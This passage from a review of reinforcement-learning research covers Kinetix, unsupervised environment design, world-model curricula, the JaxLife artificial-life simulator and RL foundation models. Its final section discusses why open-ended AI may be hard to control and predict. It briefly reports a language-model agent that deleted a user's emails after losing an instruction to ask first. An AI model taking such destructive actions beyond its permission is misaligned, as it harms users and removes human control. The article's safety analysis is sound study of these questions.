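Without changing how levels were chosen, the team capped the size of the value network's weights and trained the network to predict probabilities over ranges of return instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved results for domain randomisation, PLR, SFL and ACCEL. The experiments do not prove that weight growth caused the decline, but they make UED methods harder to compare, since a method can look poor because its student has stopped learning well. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also found that PLR earned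 higher returns than domain randomisation on random Kinetix levels, which differs from the 2024 finding on hand-made levels.

### Fine-tuning and Car-Ramp

Matthews and colleagues next tested whether general training helps an agent learn a specific task. They further trained an agent, already trained on random medium levels, on each large test level separately. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on the same levels.

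The pre-trained agent usually learned faster than agents trained from scratch. It became competent on difficult versions of the hopper and walker, which the agents trained from scratch did not solve consistently. It could not solve either level before fine-tuning, so the benefit came from useful but incomplete skills. However, it learned more slowly than the other agents on Thruster-Large-Obstacles. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for the original 5 billion steps, which makes sense only if the same agent is reused for many tasks.

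In the Car-Ramp task, a car must jump a gap to reach its goal. It first has to drive away from the goal to gain speed, but the distance reward penalises driving away. Agents trained from scratch for a billion steps never reached the goal. An agent pre-trained on random large levels succeeded in about 5% of attempts without having seen the task, and reliably after a little fine-tuning.

Those few early successes gave training something to reinforce, and they made the level's learnability about 0.05 instead of 0. But Matthews and colleagues saw pre-training overcome this kind of failure on only 2 of the 74 levels, Car-Ramp and the difficult walker. The Car-Ramp result also depends on a single pre-trained agent, so it shows that pre-training can overcome such a failure, but not how often it will.

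More varied training can limit later learning. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a sequence of different task collections. Greater variety within each collection reduced the drop in performance when the tasks changed, but with too much variety, agents levelled off at lower success rates on new tasks, even as they kept improving on old ones. Seth and colleagues found this first in a grid world and then in Kinetix. Fine-tuning a pre-trained agent once, as in Car-Ramp, does not test for this problem.

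### How general and how open-ended is it?

The agent never trained on the 74 test levels, but its generator could have produced any of them. All levels share the same physics, goal and types of object, and the agent can see the whole scene. In principle, one policy could solve every solvable level. The tests therefore measure generalisation to new arrangements of familiar parts, not to new goals or hidden information.

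The test is still demanding, because a random generator is very unlikely to assemble a working walker or pinball table, so the agent is unlikely to have practised on anything nearly identical. The results support calling the agent general on small levels and, to a lesser extent, on medium ones. On large levels, the evidence that pre-training helps later learning is stronger than the evidence for generality.

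The case for calling Kinetix open-ended is weaker. Its project page uses the term because the system can represent a wide range of tasks. But SFL only selects levels from a fixed generator, and each level size limits the number of objects. Hughes and colleagues' definition requires an open-ended system to keep producing things that are new to an observer. Kinetix has a very large supply of levels but no mechanism to keep expanding what they can contain. Matthews and colleagues describe generating levels intelligently, rather than filtering them, as a challenge for future research.

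The closest earlier project is XLand, described in DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). XLand is a three-dimensional world where each task combines a landscape, a game and other players. An agent sees the world through images and receives its goal as text, such as being near a purple cube. The training program generated tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and gradually adjusted how it generated them. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. In a precedent for the Car-Ramp result, DeepMind also tested its agents on hand-made games and found that 30 minutes of further training was enough for them to learn some complex tasks that agents could not learn from scratch.

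Matthews and colleagues argue that Kinetix can express a wider range of tasks than XLand, though they call this a subjective claim. XLand puts agents with the same kind of body in different worlds, whereas Kinetix also changes the body and the machinery. But XLand has changing goals, other players and things the agent cannot see, which Kinetix lacks. Kinetix's more decisive advantage is that it is public, while DeepMind has not released XLand's code. An open alternative, XLand-Minigrid, reduces the world to a grid.

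### From cheap simulation to costly tasks

An agent can't make billions of attempts at most real tasks. Matthews and colleagues suggest three ways fast simulation could still help. Researchers could use it to discover learning algorithms that need less real experience. They could train agents inside a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how an environment responds to actions. Or they could train an agent in simulation and fine-tune it on the real task.

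In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, including Foerster, tested the second idea on seven video games from Procgen, a benchmark whose levels are generated by a program. For each game, they recorded a million steps of expert, average and random play on 200 levels. A world model learned from these recordings to predict the next image from the previous four images and actions, and a second network predicted rewards and the end of the episode. The agent then trained entirely on play simulated by these two networks.

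Their method, IMAC, applies PLR to this imagined play. A "level" is a recorded starting point plus a number of steps to imagine, between 5 and 22. IMAC scores these levels with a variant of Positive Value Loss (PVL). The table gives the average return on real levels that were not in the recordings. The first column of results shows the best of six methods that learned directly from the recordings, and the second shows world-model training with random starting points and lengths.

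| Game | Best without world model | World model, random | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

The world model alone brought little or no improvement. Most of the gain came from choosing what to practise, which raised returns by 16% to 41% over random imagined play. These figures are averages over only three agents per game, and each took about four days to train on one GPU.

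The experiment supports the world-model approach, but in a favourable setting. The recordings included expert play and came from the same games as the tests, so the model did not have to generate unfamiliar kinds of task. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of imagined levels depends on how varied the recordings are. They hope that larger world models trained on internet video will provide more variety.

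Kinetix is poorly suited to the third route because its physics is two-dimensional and it was not designed for transfer to real robots. Robotics researchers have instead used it as a test bench. Large robot-control networks often compute a short sequence of actions at a time, and the world changes while they compute. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) introduced 12 fast-moving Kinetix tasks to measure the effect of this delay. Agents in Kinetix control forces, so they cannot hold their position while waiting for the next action.

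The method proposed there, real-time chunking (RTC), handled delays better than earlier methods. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) improved on it at delays of two steps or more by preparing the network for delay during training. In *PACT-VLA* (2026), a newer method averaged 85.8% success on the 12 tasks, against 77.8% for RTC, and its lead grew to 15 percentage points at the longest delay. *DeepPHY* (2025) uses Kinetix levels to test physical reasoning in models that process both images and text.

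## JaxLife and the arguments for open-ended learning

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced a simulated world where agents eat, breed and die, and any skill they have must come from natural selection. JaxLife has no list of tasks and sets no goal, whereas Kinetix draws its tasks from a fixed generator and gives every agent the same goal.

### The argument from evolution

The reasoning behind JaxLife starts with evolution on Earth, the only process known to have produced human intelligence. A faithful simulation of Earth over billions of years could presumably do the same, but it would take too much computation, so a practical simulation has to leave things out. Lu and colleagues decide what to keep by asking what separates humans from other animals. Their answer, taken from anthropology, is cumulative culture, in which people learn from others and improve on what they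 learned. In 2018 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues built a simple computational model in which a small bias towards learning from others was enough to start this process.

If culture is what matters, a simulation can skip chemistry, physics and the evolution of bodies, but it must contain something worth inventing. Agents in earlier simulated worlds had learned to barter, signal and use tools, but they had no way to build an advanced machine or communicate about mathematics. JaxLife therefore includes robots that agents can program.

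The riskiest step in the argument is the assumption, acknowledged by Lu and colleagues, that agents can develop higher reasoning without first evolving control and perception. Humans developed culture with eyes, hands and brains that had already evolved over a very long time, whereas JaxLife's agents begin as neural networks with random weights. The 2018 model doesn't settle the question, because it describes agents statistically and leaves out how they perceive and act.

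### Energy, agents and robots

The world is a grid of cells. Each cell holds some energy, gains more at every step and determines how much energy an agent uses for each action there. Agents can alter the land, for example by making it more fertile, but it gradually returns to its natural state, and richer land returns faster. The natural state also changes slowly.

An agent observes nearby terrain, agents and robots. It can move, eat, alter the land, send messages and reproduce, all in the same step. Every action uses energy, and older agents need more energy to survive. An agent with enough energy can copy itself, and the simulator makes small random changes to the copy's weights. There is no reward function, but networks that are good at eating and reproducing leave more copies. The weights stay fixed during an agent's life, but the network has a memory, so an agent can respond differently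 when the same situation recurs.

Robots don't reproduce or use energy, and they act several times for each step an agent takes. Each has a memory and a program, both stored as lists of numbers, and a message sent to a robot changes its program. At every step the robot also reads the messages m₁ and m₂ of the two entities closest to it, and combines them with its memory:

action = f(memory, m₁, m₂)

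The program selects f from a short list of options. One option multiplies the memory by m₁, entry by entry, and adds m₂. Suppose the memory has a 1 in the "move" and "push" entries and zeros elsewhere, and m₂ is all zeros. If the nearest agent's message has a 1 in both of those entries, the robot moves and pushes the agent along. If the message is all zeros, the robot does nothing. Lu and colleagues designed this robot by hand to let agents travel using less energy than walking. They also designed robots that fertilise the land, patrol between marks on the ground, or pass a signal across the map.

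### Universal computation with Rule 110

Lu and colleagues proved that, on an infinitely large map, JaxLife's robots can carry out any computation that a computer can, a property called Turing-completeness. Their proof shows that the robots can imitate Rule 110, a simple system that already has this property. Rule 110 updates a row of 0s and 1s. Each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours:

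| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The row 00010, with 0s beyond both ends, becomes 00110 after one step. The first two cells each have the pattern 000, so they stay 0. The third has 001 and becomes 1. The fourth has 010 and stays 1, and the fifth has 100 and stays 0. The next two steps give 01110 and 11010. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that this rule can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row.

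In JaxLife, a line of robots represents the row, and each robot's memory holds one bit. The available functions include a lookup table with eight entries, exactly enough for Rule 110. Each robot reads its neighbours' bits, looks up its own new bit, writes it on the ground and moves one cell down the map, so the line leaves a record of every earlier row behind it.

A second construction uses layers of robots to compute logical functions of n inputs. Lu and colleagues state that n columns of n robots are enough for any such function. That can't be right for large n, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions and far fewer ways to arrange and program n² robots. The claim does hold if more robots are allowed.

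Both constructions show what is possible in the world when a person sets up the robots, but not that such machines are likely to evolve. Lu and colleagues report no such machines that evolved.

### What evolved

Each run lasted 65,536 steps on one graphics processor. With 128 agents and 32 robots, the land at first looked random. Later the agents formed diagonal stripes of food-producing land and travelled along them, while energy use rose sharply. The robots moved along the same stripes and helped make the land more fertile. Then the stripes collapsed and energy use fell.

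Lu and colleagues call this rudimentary agriculture and tool use. "Tool use" may be an overstatement, because any message can change a robot's program, whether or not the change helps the sender. Measuring how much the robots contributed would require runs without them, but Lu and colleagues leave comparisons that disable parts of the simulation to future work.

As evidence of communication, JaxLife measures how much an agent's action would change if the messages it received changed slightly. This sensitivity rose gradually in most runs, which shows that messages increasingly influenced behaviour, but not that they carried information, since an agent can react to a message that carries none.

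The results also depended on the maximum number of agents:

| Measure | Fewer than 256 agents | 256 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Fairly steady | Peaks followed by sharp declines |
| Eating | Almost constant, except with 32 agents | Almost constant |
| Fertility of the land | Fairly steady | Declining |
| Sensitivity to messages | Slowly rising | Near zero |

Small populations formed no meaningful patterns on the map, while larger ones formed large-scale patterns such as the stripes. In the population of 256, the agents repeatedly exhausted their main source of food. Lu and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned to ignore messages because so many senders behaved randomly. They also warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions, so differences between population sizes may be partly due to chance.

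None of this amounts to cumulative culture, which would require agents to learn something from others, improve it and pass it on, until later generations could do things that no agent could have worked out alone. JaxLife's agents inherit their parents' weights, and everything observed could have spread that way. The most elaborate structure they built fell apart before they developed it into anything better. One test would be to raise new agents without messages from older ones, on land that no ancestor had altered, and see whether they lost any skills. Lu and colleagues propose adding near-extinction events to the world, which might encourage agents to store information for future generations.

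### Later simulators

A person still has to choose the rules of a world like JaxLife. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, handed part of this work to a model trained on images and text. Their method, ASAL, runs many simulations with different settings θ and converts each picture into a list of numbers z that describes its content. To find an open-ended simulation, it looks for the settings whose pictures least resemble their own past:

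θ\* = argmin over θ of E_T [ max over T′ < T of ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩ ]

The product ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩ is large when the model represents two pictures similarly. The formula compares each picture with its closest match from earlier in the run and favours settings where even that match is poor. ASAL found new lifelike patterns in several abstract worlds and found cellular automata as open-ended as Conway's Game of Life. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model that keeps proposing new targets for the search. Both methods score a world by its appearance, so they could give JaxLife a high score for striking stripes but would probably miss a useful language among its agents.

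In *Microcosmos*, Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial life needs physical grounding, and they group JaxLife with more abstract simulators. Their creatures are elastic threads in a viscous fluid, and simulation time grows linearly with the number of particles, up to 500,000. So far, the creatures evolve under a score for swimming and finding food. The team leaves birth, death and large-scale open-ended evolution to future work, so *Microcosmos* does not yet test whether physics helps culture to emerge.

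### Narrow environments and narrow agents

Foerster's group also argues for open-ended learning without relying on evolution. The argument starts from the claim that an agent learns only what its training requires. Most reinforcement learning environments offer a narrow set of similar scenarios, and Matthews and colleagues argue that this limits how well agents generalise. If so, a general agent would need to train on a much wider range of tasks. Foerster made a related complaint in January 2025, when he told Cashin-Garbutt that current algorithms need engineering effort for every new problem.

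The failures of narrowly trained agents support the first part of this argument. Its weak point is the assumption that a wide range of tasks will produce a wide range of abilities. JaxLife allows any computation, yet its agents could survive by eating and by spreading fertile land, so nothing forced them to do more. In Kinetix, where a score function does push agents towards harder levels, Seth and colleagues found that too much variety could hold back later learning.

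The JaxLife experiments were small, but a bigger run may not help unless the world also rewards complicated inventions. Lu and colleagues expect longer runs with more agents to be interesting, but the agents in their largest population ran out of food and ignored messages. Kinetix supports the case for larger experiments, since its agents kept improving for up to a trillion steps once Beukman and colleagues ran enough environments in parallel.

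### Simulation when human data runs short

Another argument for open-ended learning is that human data is finite, while a simulator can keep supplying new experience for as long as someone pays for the computing. Foerster discussed this with Chris Lu on a February 2025 podcast, in a chapter that Metacast's *ImageNet Moment for Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) lists as "Data Wall Challenges and Simulation-Based Solutions". Companies train language models on human text, and the research group Epoch AI projects that they will have used all of the roughly 300 trillion tokens of public human text between 2026 and 2032. According to Matthews and colleagues, an agent that learns only from recordings of behaviour often cannot exceed the abilities they contain.

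Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants agents to learn by acting in the real world rather than in a simulation. "Any simulation of it is like, microscopic," he said in August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data …* Someone also has to choose what to simulate, so human judgement limits what the agent can discover.

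This objection is strongest against a plan to learn everything in simulation. Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that his research mainly aims to make reinforcement learning need less real-world experience, so simulation serves as preparation for that experience. He has also acknowledged that his tools have limits. In an invited talk, *Reinforcement Learning at the Hyperscale* (Foerster, 2024), he planned to cover the failure modes of relying on environments that run on graphics processors. Simulation is also easier to defend where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In physical tasks, the defence depends on whether skills learned in simulation still work in the real world, which neither Kinetix nor JaxLife tests.

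### A foundation model for decisions

A foundation model is a network trained once on a broad range of data and then adapted to many uses. Foerster's lecture slides, also titled *Reinforcement Learning at the Hyperscale*, introduce Kinetix with the question "Can we learn a foundation model for decision making?" and then present its fine-tuning results as an example of what such a model makes possible. Matthews and colleagues compare random Kinetix levels, most of which are trivial or impossible, to the text used to pre-train a language model, which varies greatly in quality. Broad training on such levels might still give an agent general skills that it could adapt to a specific task with a little practice.

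The analogy is limited because even poor writing contains facts about the world and clues about what people want, which a random arrangement of shapes lacks. The fine-tuning results in Kinetix show that practice on random scenes can still help with hand-made ones, but both kinds of scene share the same physics and goal.

In *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, Zighem and Vie (2026) also complain mainly about the lack of a suitable range of training tasks. They argue that researchers keep training on hand-picked families of tasks and get models that suit only those families. This criticism applies less to Kinetix, whose designers deliberately gave it a wide range of tasks, but even Kinetix contains only one family of physics tasks.

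Zighem and Vie built a small alternative from abstract decision problems. A program generates problems with up to a few dozen states and two to four actions, varying how the states connect, how much chance is involved and where the rewards are. It solves each problem exactly, simulates some exploration and trains a network to recover the best policy from what the exploration found. The network receives a table with one row for each pair of state s and action a:

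[ N(s,a), r̂(s,a), P̂(·|s,a) ]

N counts how often the explorer tried the action in that state, r̂ is the average reward it received, and P̂ records how often each next state followed. On a five-by-five grid with four moves, this makes 100 rows of 27 numbers, regardless of how long the exploration lasts.

The network then tackled standard test problems without any change to its weights. The table gives the median number of episodes each method took to converge, over 12 runs:

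| Problem | Pre-trained network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grid | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| 5×5 grid | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

UCB-VI and Q-learning are standard algorithms that start each problem from scratch. The result shows that training on artificial problems can speed up learning on unfamiliar ones, at least when the problems are tiny. It gives little guidance for robots or Kinetix, because the method must list every state. Zighem and Vie expect difficulty even going from about 50 states to 500, and the table is not enough when an agent cannot see everything that matters.

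### Language models that act

In January 2025, Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that large language models were "not very good at decision-making or taking actions". He expected reinforcement learning to address this weakness and to become important once current language-model approaches had run their course.

Language models now work as agents, and some can control a simulated humanoid robot, so Foerster's description of them is out of date. But he was right about the importance of reinforcement learning, which developers use to train such agents after pre-training them on text. It became important as a way to improve language models while they were still progressing.

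The most general agents so far got their broad knowledge from human text, not from random physics tasks, so a foundation model for decisions no longer has to be trained from scratch. This changes the case for Kinetix more than the case for simulation, because simulated tasks can still teach a language model skills that text describes badly. A language model can also write new tasks, as *Dreaming in Code* showed in Craftax. Foerster's slides end with the open question of what large-scale reinforcement learning should look like in an age of agentic language models.

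### Safety and open release

When Cashin-Garbutt asked how Foerster's laboratory ensures its methods are safe, Foerster said its algorithms will only be able to solve the tasks they train on. He contrasted them with extremely powerful, open-ended generative systems, which have their own safety problems. He accepted that someone could use his group's algorithms to cause harm. His remedy was to release everything the group makes so that people who build defences can study it. He called this openness "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term". He also objected to power accumulating in companies that keep their models closed.

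The first answer is hard to reconcile with Kinetix, which his group had published only a few months earlier. Kinetix was meant to produce a general agent, and the agent solved levels it had never trained on. Foerster may have meant that the agent can do nothing outside its own kind of task. That is true, and an agent that pushes shapes around a two-dimensional room poses no threat. But this reassurance depends on the agents being limited, so it weakens as the research succeeds.

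In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why open-ended systems may be especially hard to control. They distinguish between what the designer wants, what the system rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. JaxLife's designers want reasoning and tool use. Its rules favour agents that gather energy and reproduce, and the agents inherit whatever tendencies helped their ancestors do so. The run with 256 agents is a harmless example of this gap. Selection favoured constant eating, and the population exhausted its main source of food.

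Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, because the evidence on whether anyone can steer such systems is inconclusive. They do suggest experiments, such as stopping a simulation, continuing it several times with different random numbers and measuring how far the copies diverge. JaxLife would suit this test, since it runs on one graphics processor and its outcomes vary widely.

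Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness that open-ended systems are unpredictable. If a system always goes on to produce something harder to predict, a safety check today is weak evidence about the safety of what it produces later. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a fixed reward, so observers have at least some basis for predicting what an agent will do.

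The derivation proves less than the title suggests. A system could invent unpredictable board games forever without hurting anyone, so showing harm requires a separate argument. The definition requires an observer to get better at predicting as they keep watching, which favours repeated testing over a single check before release. Sheth and colleagues also recommend continuous testing. One of their examples is an agent that deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. This serious memory failure in a language-model agent doesn't show that searching for novelty causes harm.

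By this standard, Kinetix raises little concern because its reward is fixed and its set of tasks is bounded. JaxLife has no fixed reward, but its agents are weak and confined to a simulation. The warning applies to the systems that might follow them. Hughes and colleagues, who argue strongly for open-ended AI, say that researchers must work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works.

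Open release creates a different problem, because attackers as well as defenders can study published code, and nobody can recall it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society that shares every scientific finding with one where a central agency controls research. Sharing everything speeds up progress but may also spread better methods of making weapons, while central control may stifle discovery. Foerster's concern about concentrated power is a reason to avoid central control, but it doesn't remove the danger of sharing everything. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that designers of open-ended systems could learn from security researchers' responsible disclosure of software flaws, which falls between the two.
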